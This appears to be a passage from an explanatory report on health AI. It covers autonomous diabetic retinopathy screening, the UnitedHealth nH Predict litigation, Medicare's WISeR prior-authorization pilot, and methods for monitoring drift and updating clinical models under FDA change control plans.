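After adjustment for differences between patients, testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than elsewhere. The study highlights that the gap in testing between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. Black and White patients at the AI clinics started with almost equal testing rates, and Black patients were then tested more often. The strongest evidence of fairer access is the rise among Medicaid patients, who started with a much lower rate. Testing rose little among people who preferred a language other than English, but the AI clinics had only about 120 of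 them a year, so the true change is uncertain.

Health system managers chose which clinics got the system rather than assigning it at random, and the pandemic came between the two measurements. A randomised trial gives better evidence that the system causes the difference. In Wolf, Channa and colleagues' *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), some young people had an AI eye test during a diabetes appointment, with a result in about ten minutes. The others received the usual advice to see an eye doctor, and *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* puts the figure for that group at 22%. Abràmoff is a co-author of both the Johns Hopkins study and the trial.

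### Whether patients reach a specialist

Screening prevents vision loss only if patients with the disease get treatment. Three studies compared how many patients saw a specialist after AI-supported screening and after the usual process.

| Place | Type of study | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Randomised trial | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Rwanda | Randomised trial | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Stanford, United States | Cohort | 35.5% | 12.0% |

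The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran the Tanzanian trial with a medical centre in the country. Its *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that the trial covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The Rwandan figures come from *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for retinopathy. In Rwanda, one group heard the AI's result immediately and the other waited for a human grader, so the speed of the answer probably explains much of the benefit. The Stanford figures come from *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*. Only the Stanford programme used IDx-DR, and it used human graders as well.

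Even with AI, about half to two thirds of these patients did not attend. If 100 people have the disease, half get tested, the system detects 87% of those, and 36% of the people it flags see a specialist, then about 16 of the 100 reach care. A perfect algorithm would raise that number to 18, while doubling attendance at the specialist would raise it to 31. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a 2026 commentary, similarly argues that an accurate autonomous model has little value unless it improves results for the health system. It warns that a positive screen can leave patients or overloaded services with costs they cannot bear.

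### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google's model was very accurate in the laboratory. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports that the model, trained on 128,175 images, had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on one test collection, and similar figures on another.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Thai nurses screened for diabetic eye disease before they had Google's software. They photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to distant specialists. They often emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking images at a time, then waited another week or two for answers. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. The research team visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched nurses use the software and interviewed them.

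The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Google had set a high threshold for image quality so that the model would not assess poor photographs, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The software also had to send each image to a remote server. One nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

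Under the original rules, patients with unreadable images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. The American trial offers some support for this caution, since 10 of the 33 people with unreadable photographs in that trial had the disease. But the extra visit burdened patients who had to miss work or find transport. It also frustrated nurses, especially when they believed that a rejected image showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary.

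Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the unreadable images alongside the patient's records and decided who needed to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients the journey without requiring the model to grade unreadable images, but it took up the time of specialists, who are in short supply in Thailand.

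Agyei lists the Thai clinics as one of four cases in which responsibility for clinical AI is unclear. When a photograph fails, the cause may be the nurse's technique, the room, the camera or the developer's threshold, and no single party controls all of them.

### The later Thai results

Google also measured the system's accuracy during this period. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the system did not work autonomously. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference standard.

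| Vision-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The model therefore missed fewer dangerous cases than the specialists, with about the same rate of false alarms. Its sensitivity is not directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87.2%, which also covers milder disease. IDx-DR's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 97.4%, but that figure came from only 38 patients.

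The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor vision or unreadable images. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the study did not prove that faster results led more patients to attend appointments or saved specialists' time. They add that slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solution, and that extra referrals achieve little where specialist care is unavailable.

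### Whether ethical design explains the difference

IDx-DR had fewer early problems than Google's system, and its developers credit its design for its even performance across racial groups. The evidence does not establish that the design was the cause. No study has compared the two systems on the same patients, and company staff or founders helped write most of the research on both.

The settings also differed. In the American trial, IDx supplied equipment, training and eye drops to ten sites, and the participants were volunteers. Of these participants, 23.6% needed the drops before the system could give a result. Without this step in the clinic's procedure, IDx-DR would have failed to give a result about as often as Google's software did in Thailand, although the Thai figure counts images rather than patients.

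Ordinary American clinics can have the same trouble. Bonavitacola (2026) reports in *AAO 2026* that Mass General Brigham installed AI cameras, whose product name is not given, in 20 clinics over three years. Only 72% of roughly 4,000 examinations produced a photograph good enough for a decision, so about 1,100 ended without a result.

Google showed care about ethics by sending researchers to watch nurses at work before any wide release, publishing the problems they found and changing its rules. IDx deserves credit for testing its system with inexperienced operators before seeking authorisation, which gave US regulators a realistic estimate of accuracy. The best-supported lesson is the narrow one that a developer should test the camera, the staff, the connection and the referral process together with the model.

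Independent comparisons would help buyers more than developers' accounts do. In August 2026, *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, described a test of four commercial systems on the same Tanzanian images. The test did not include LumineticsCore or Google's model.

### Use of the two systems today

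The maker of LumineticsCore, now called Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's test of a version with a cheaper, handheld camera, which could suit clinics that cannot afford the original equipment. The handheld camera takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina, so the company had to test accuracy again. Rival autonomous products include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS.

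Google's model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, according to Google's *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI*. In 2024 the company licensed it to two partners in India and one in Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients. Google said at the time that the partners still had to seek local regulatory approval. Thailand's share is about 1 million, or 100,000 a year, enough to test roughly 2% of the country's 4.5 million people with diabetes.

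## Algorithms in Medicare coverage decisions

Insurers use health AI systems to help decide which care to pay for. If an insurer refuses to pay, the patient may have to spend thousands of dollars or go without treatment.

Two disputes in the United States concern accountability to such patients. In one, patients are suing UnitedHealth Group, a large insurer, over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long people will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The other concerns WISeR, a government pilot that began in six states in January 2026. It pays technology companies to use AI to help review requests for treatment.

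### Medicare, prior authorization and appeals

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for care directly. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide coverage under contracts with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved the treatment in advance. Insurers also review stays already under way, and may stop paying before the patient's doctor thinks the patient should leave. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at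 least in part. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, but it denied 22.5% of the requests it received, according to Fierce Healthcare's coverage of the analysis.

A Medicare Advantage patient whose nursing coverage is ending can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions, and can then ask it to reconsider. The next levels are an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. Patients normally must complete every level before suing.

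### How nH Predict estimates a stay

naviHealth, which developed the nH Predict tool, began reviewing nursing care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which draws on reporting by STAT, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. It then estimates the care the patient will need, the length of the stay and a target discharge date.

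UnitedHealth Group denies that description. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead.

An accurate estimate of this kind can still be a bad rule for ending coverage. Suppose half of the earlier patients who resembled a new one needed more than 17 days of care. A prediction of 17 days would help a nurse decide when to order a wheelchair. But if the insurer stopped paying on day 17, it would cut off about half of such patients too early. The length of past stays depends partly on what insurers agreed to pay for, so it is an imperfect proxy for need, as cost was in the care-management score.

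The main dispute is about how UnitedHealth used the estimates. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who reviews the patient's information against Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

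The patients allege that managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth denies this too. Such a target would leave almost no room for clinical judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, his physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. His estate and other patients or their families want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth has denied since November 2019 because of nH Predict.

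In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let part of the case proceed. None of the patients had completed every level of appeal, but he excused them partly because waiting could cause them harm that later payment would not repair. They also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages, so that nobody could finish the process. A judge must assume such allegations are true at that stage of a lawsuit, so the ruling does not establish them.

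The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The remaining two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The court may therefore decide the case based on who made UnitedHealth's coverage decisions, without ever determining whether nH Predict is accurate.

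In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what the company must disclose to the patients' lawyers (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
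| Names of the people who developed it | General figures on revenue and profits |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital stays | Other documents about its purchase of naviHealth |
| Pay, evaluation and disciplinary records for staff who make recommendations on such care | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

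The staff records should help show whether the alleged 1% target existed. The patients' experts will find it harder to test the predictions without the code and data.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to look more closely, but it cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone because the company changed its reviewers and software at the same time.

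The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. In her *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole class. She expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care.

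### The alleged 90% error rate

News reports often repeat the patients' allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In the complaint, the patients base this figure on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal to the insurer or an administrative law judge. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source is a KFF report on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are not Medicare plans.

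UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90% figure and suggests that it relates to the whole Medicare Advantage market. But even if both of the patients' figures were right, they would not reveal how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials:

1. Patients appeal 0.2% of them, or 200.
2. Reviewers overturn 90% of those, or 180.
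3. Nobody reviews the other 99,800.

The 180 reversals are 0.18% of all denials. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, the overall error rate is 0.18%. If every one of them was wrong, it is 99.98%. In general, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that are wrong. If each successful appeal corrects an error and each unsuccessful one does not, then:

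overall error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The table compares the complaint's figures with KFF's figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024.

| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong (u) | Complaint: 0.2% appealed, 90% overturned | KFF: 11.5% appealed, 80.7% overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| 100% | Almost 100% | 97.8% |

The result depends almost entirely on u, which nobody has measured. The value of u may be low because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, or high because many patients in nursing facilities are too ill to appeal or have no family to help them.

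An appeal can succeed even when the first decision was reasonable, because the doctor may have sent missing records in the meantime. The patients themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest cases before a judge, and if so, those reversals are weak evidence of the medical merits. The reversal rate also measures the insurer's denials rather than the algorithm's predictions. Evaluating nH Predict would require comparing its predicted stays with the care patients needed.

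KFF's figures are still concerning. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024 only because someone appealed. An insurer or regulator could estimate u to within 5 percentage points by asking independent clinicians to review a random sample of about 385 denials that nobody appealed.

### How WISeR pays its reviewers

Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for 13 services since 1 January 2026 if they want assurance that traditional Medicare will pay. These include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some areas, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS considers all 13 prone to fraud, waste or misuse. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

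There is a reasonable case for checking such services. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising the pilot. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to risk.

However, the way CMS pays its six vendors creates the opposite incentive. Hanson reports in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that each vendor receives a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, puts that share at up to 20%. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews.

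CMS included two financial safeguards. A vendor loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins an appeal, and it is paid less if it scores poorly on speed and accuracy. According to records EFF obtained, a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

To see how effective these safeguards are, suppose a vendor earns $200, or 20%, for each $1,000 procedure it denies, and 12 of every 100 patients it wrongly denies appeal and win.

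| Denials | Pay before any penalty | Pay after a 10% penalty for wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct | $200,000 | No penalty |
| 1,000 correct, 100 wrong | $217,600 | $195,840 |
| 1,000 correct, 200 wrong | $235,200 | $211,680 |

A vendor that makes 100 wrong denials earns less than it would have by being careful, but at 200 it earns more because the penalty has reached its limit. The safeguards therefore work best against vendors that make few mistakes, unless CMS also withholds payments or ends the contract. No published evidence shows that a vendor has denied requests to earn more, but patients have to trust that none will.

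### CMS's letters to four vendors

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. In October, EFF published more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The pages include letters in which CMS raised problems with four of the six vendors between January and March. The table draws on Hanson's account of the letters and replies.

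| Vendor | Problem raised by CMS | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
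| Virtix Health (Washington) | Letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denials raised questions | None in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal missed a deadline that CMS had already extended | None in the release |

The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising its vendors, and CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer. The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care or was harmed.

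In other records, medical staff report harm to patients. In feedback forms about the Ohio programme, providers described patients crying in pain while they waited for approval. One request in the pilot went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Providers have a financial interest in these procedures, and the people who fill in feedback forms are not a random sample. But a patient who qualified for an injection and waited an extra month in pain has been harmed, even if the vendor eventually approved it.

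*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had travelled two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval, so he had to make the trip again a month or so later.

### Human review and the approval rates in Texas

CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that CMS defends the WISeR pilot by saying that clinicians decide when to recommend against payment and that the pilot doesn't change Medicare's coverage or payment policies.

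The most widely quoted figures on this review come from Texas, where vendors approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) traces these figures to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited when it filed its lawsuit. They are not from the records that CMS released.

Out of every 100 requests, 62 were approved at once, 22 were approved later and 16 were not approved. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the 38 requests that did not pass at first, but those 22 patients had to wait. Clinicians may have corrected many of the software's mistakes, or doctors may have supplied missing paperwork. The second explanation would fit the wording in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which gives 62% as the approval rate "on first submission".

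EFF compares the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is weak because WISeR covers only services that CMS suspects are overused, so a lower rate is expected. The records show larger differences between vendors. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Someone would have to review the cases to find out whether those denials were right.

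### Whether WISeR reduces wasteful care

Neprash and Barnett published an early study of the pilot in *JAMA* in October 2026, comparing how often patients received the targeted services in the six states and elsewhere during the first half of the year. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the study in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
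|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

Use of the services that CMS left out did not change significantly (last row), which suggests that prior authorization caused most of the fall in the others. But the effect weakened in the second quarter, and the study could not determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful. The fall in use does not show that they would have been, because refusing requests at random would also reduce the number of procedures.

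CMS has other ways to cut waste. On the day WISeR began, the agency set a flat price for skin substitutes across Medicare. Think Global Health reports that this should save nearly $20 billion a year. Unlike prior authorization, a price cut does not require anyone to judge whether a particular patient needs the treatment.

### The federal auditor and Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document that launched WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. This is compatible with CMS's statement that coverage policy is unchanged, because a company with a stake in the outcome can take over applying the same rules.

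Congress has not stopped the WISeR pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A temporary spending law then left it running, but that law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS to release more data on the pilot, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

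### What a patient needs to challenge a decision

A patient first needs prompt notice of a coverage decision. Glennette Kell, one of the people suing UnitedHealth, says she learned on 14 September 2023 that her nursing coverage would end on 16 September, while pins still held her leg immobile. Two days is little time to arrange an appeal or another place to live. The Arizona patients whose vendor sent no letters were worse off, because patients can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

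The notice also has to give reasons specific enough to dispute. A doctor who reads only "not medically necessary" cannot tell which record to send. A useful letter would name the Medicare criterion the patient failed to meet and the facts behind that finding. If an algorithm contributed, the letter should include its output. The patients in the lawsuit allege that UnitedHealth's staff refused to release nH Predict reports because they were proprietary, which UnitedHealth denies. Kell says the company would not tell her which doctor had decided her case.

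A clinician's signature is a weak safeguard if the clinician cannot realistically disagree. Automation bias, targets, or lack of time can lead reviewers to accept a wrong recommendation. CMS could publish how often reviewers overrule the software and how long they spend on each case. It could also have some reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation, then compare the results.

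Appeals have to be fast enough to affect the patient's care. Kell won her first appeal on 27 September, eleven days after her coverage ended. She says UnitedHealth had sent another denial the day before. She lost a later appeal and paid about $10,000 to stay in the facility. A hospital executive quoted in the complaint says the whole process can take up to two and a half years, sometimes longer than the patient lives. If insurers had to keep paying until the first independent decision, patients would not bear the cost of delay, although insurers would pay for some unnecessary days.

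WISeR vendors' pay should not depend on whether they approve or deny a request. CMS could pay them for each review and add a bonus for decisions that independent clinicians confirm in a random sample of both approvals and denials. Vendors might then have less reason to look hard for waste, but they would no longer profit from a wrong denial that nobody appeals.

Finally, outsiders need access to records, because one patient cannot see a pattern across thousands of cases. In both disputes, getting the records took a lawsuit. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy and bias. After the first release of records, EFF said important questions about the AI systems remained. Federal disclosure rules for health-record software do not solve this problem, because they were not written for insurers' own tools.

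### State laws on denials by AI

Several states have passed laws against leaving denials to software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The software must also account for the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups. Arizona and Texas have passed laws with similar aims. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, connects such state efforts to a wider interest in preserving the role of human reviewers.

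These laws offer little help to the patients in either dispute. Federal standards override state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency, and WISeR is a federal programme. A ban on denials by AI alone would also not resolve the main questions, because UnitedHealth and CMS both say that clinicians already make the final decision. A stronger law would require insurers to prove that their clinicians can and sometimes do disagree with the software.

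## Updating and replacing tools already in use

In the maintenance stage, developers and hospitals have to notice when a health AI system's performance drifts, update the system without making it worse, and decide when to replace it. They may also have obligations to patients for whom an earlier version gave wrong results.

### Kinds of drift and how to detect them

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two kinds of drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, for example because a laboratory's new instrument gives different values. In concept drift, the same inputs come to have a different meaning. For example, if treatment for a disease improves, a test result that used to signal a high risk of death may signal a lower one. Rebocho and colleagues also describe fairness drift, in which performance changes unequally across subgroups.

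The table shows what a hospital could monitor for the asthma score.

| What to monitor | Example | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of children with a recent steroid prescription | No |
| Outputs | Share of children flagged | No |
| Calibration | Predicted attacks compared with actual attacks | Yes |
| Subgroup errors | Share of attacks missed among publicly insured children | Yes |

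Some drift calls for fixing a technical error instead of replacing the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that a change in a hospital's information systems can introduce such errors, and that correcting them may restore performance. For example, if new software records weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the hospital should convert the figures and leave the model unchanged.

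An overall figure can hide fairness drift. Suppose the score used to catch 40 of 50 attacks among publicly insured children and 40 of 50 among privately insured ones, and now catches 35 in the first group and 45 in the second. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%. But checking many subgroups produces false alarms. A hospital that tests ten subgroups every month at the usual 5% significance level runs 120 tests a year, and about six will show a change by chance.

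*Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that technical staff measure the gaps and that clinical governance bodies judge how much each gap matters by the harm it could do to patients. The response may be to recalibrate or suspend the system.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time and sets limits for ordinary random variation. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths a month across a group of hospitals. Chance alone would make the actual number vary with a standard deviation of about 10, so a simple chart might raise an alarm below 70 or above 130.

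Such a chart is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the monthly differences. One version calculates a running total, S, as follows:

S this month = max(0, S last month + actual deaths − predicted deaths − 5)

The 5 allows for small differences that do not matter. The hospitals might set the alarm to go off when S exceeds 40.

| Month | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Running total |
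|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 112 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 118 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 109 | 24 |
| 4 | 100 | 121 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 115 | 50 |

No single month comes near 130, but the CUSUM alarm goes off in month five. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several research teams that have used this method to monitor medical AI. The alarm shows that the model underestimates deaths, but not why. The cause could be sicker patients, worse care or a fault in the data.

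### Outcomes that arrive late

The asthma score predicts attacks over the next twelve months, so the hospital must wait a year to learn whether a prediction was right. Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 new children a month, of whom 100 will have an attack within a year. On 1 January, a new ordering system stops sending steroid prescriptions to the score, and the score's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%.

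The score now misses 40 children a month instead of 20. The hospital won't have complete outcomes for January's children until the following January. By then, the fault will have caused the score to miss 240 more children. The hospital could check sooner by counting attacks in the first three months, though the smaller numbers would make the result less certain. A chart of the inputs would show within days that steroid prescriptions had disappeared.

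Experiments on medical images support monitoring a model's inputs as well as its results. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three ways of detecting changes in data, such as the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect these changes, and that detection depended heavily on the number of patients. But a change in inputs does not prove that the model has become less accurate, so an alarm is a reason to investigate before retraining.

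### Alerts that prevent the attacks they predict

In the made-up validation, the asthma score flagged 170 of 1,000 children, and 80 of those had an attack. Suppose the nurse now calls all 170 families, and her calls prevent half of the 80 attacks.

| | No calls | Calls to flagged families |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 170 flagged children | 80 | 40 |
| Attacks among the 830 other children | 20 | 20 |
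| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The score still finds high-risk children as well as it did before, but a hospital that looked only at these measures might retire it. Retraining it on the new records could do more harm. The retrained model would assign a risk of about 24% to children like those flagged before, so many would drop below the threshold. The nurse would stop calling their families, and the attacks would return.

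One remedy is to record every call so that analysts can account for its effect. A hospital could also withhold calls from a few flagged children at random, but some of them would then have preventable attacks. If the nurse has time for only 120 of the 170 calls, she could instead choose at random among children with similar scores, and the hospital could compare those she called with those she did not have time to call. This would be fairer because she would still make every call she had time for.

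### Drift in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested drift detection on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. The researchers trained a model on records from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

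Each day, the detector compared the model's predictions for patients from the latest 14 days with those for earlier patients. A statistical test then estimated whether the difference was too large to be due to chance. This method did not require data on which patients had died.

Some changes had much larger effects than others. Two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage without causing a detectable shift. At another, staff changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and the area under the curve for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. The detector found no overall shift for the pandemic but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Michigan's sepsis alerts surged at about the same time.

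The team then retrained the model when the detector signalled a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version updated the model every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model lose older patterns.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model raised the area under the curve by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. This gain is surprisingly large because the area cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing. It is more credible that updating helped than that it helped by this much. The study also used past records, so the predictions never affected anyone's care or the outcomes used to update the model.

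### What a change control plan contains

A developer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from untested updates, but it can delay a correction for drift. A change control plan lets the agency authorise specified updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the three parts of such a plan.

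| Part | What the developer has to set out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria, release the update and tell users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the combined effect of all the changes |

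The changes must keep the device within its intended use. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA recommends keeping to a small number of specific changes that the developer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from another camera, or improving performance for a subgroup that previously had too few patients. FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that developers limit how far these updates can go.

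A developer that departs from its plan will probably need new authorisation. If it sells the device without that authorisation, the agency could seize the product or seek a court order.

### A hypothetical update to an intensive-care alarm

One of the agency's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The developer wants to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The numbers below are invented.

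1. The developer writes a plan to retrain the model. The new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must be no more than 3 percentage points below the original's 90%.
2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
3. A year later, the developer collects new records. It sets aside 1,000 emergencies from hospitals whose data it has not used for training.
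4. The developer retrains the model and tests both versions on those emergencies. The original detects 900 and the new version 895. False alarms fall from 40 to 30 per 100 patient-days.
5. The developer calculates a margin of error. The two versions disagree on 65 emergencies, 35 of which only the original detected and 30 of which only the new version did. The difference in sensitivity is −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2.1 to 1.1.
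6. The whole interval is above −3, so the new version passes. If the fall in false alarms is also statistically significant, the developer releases the update, revises the instructions and tells hospitals what has changed.

The same result could hide a decline among older patients. Suppose 100 of the emergencies involved patients over 80, and the original version detected 90 of them but the new version detected only 82. A plan with no test for older patients would allow the release. If the protocol also limited the observed fall in every age group to 5 points, the developer would have to record the failure and withhold the update. The agency asks developers how they will detect changes in subgroups and whether they could return to an earlier version.

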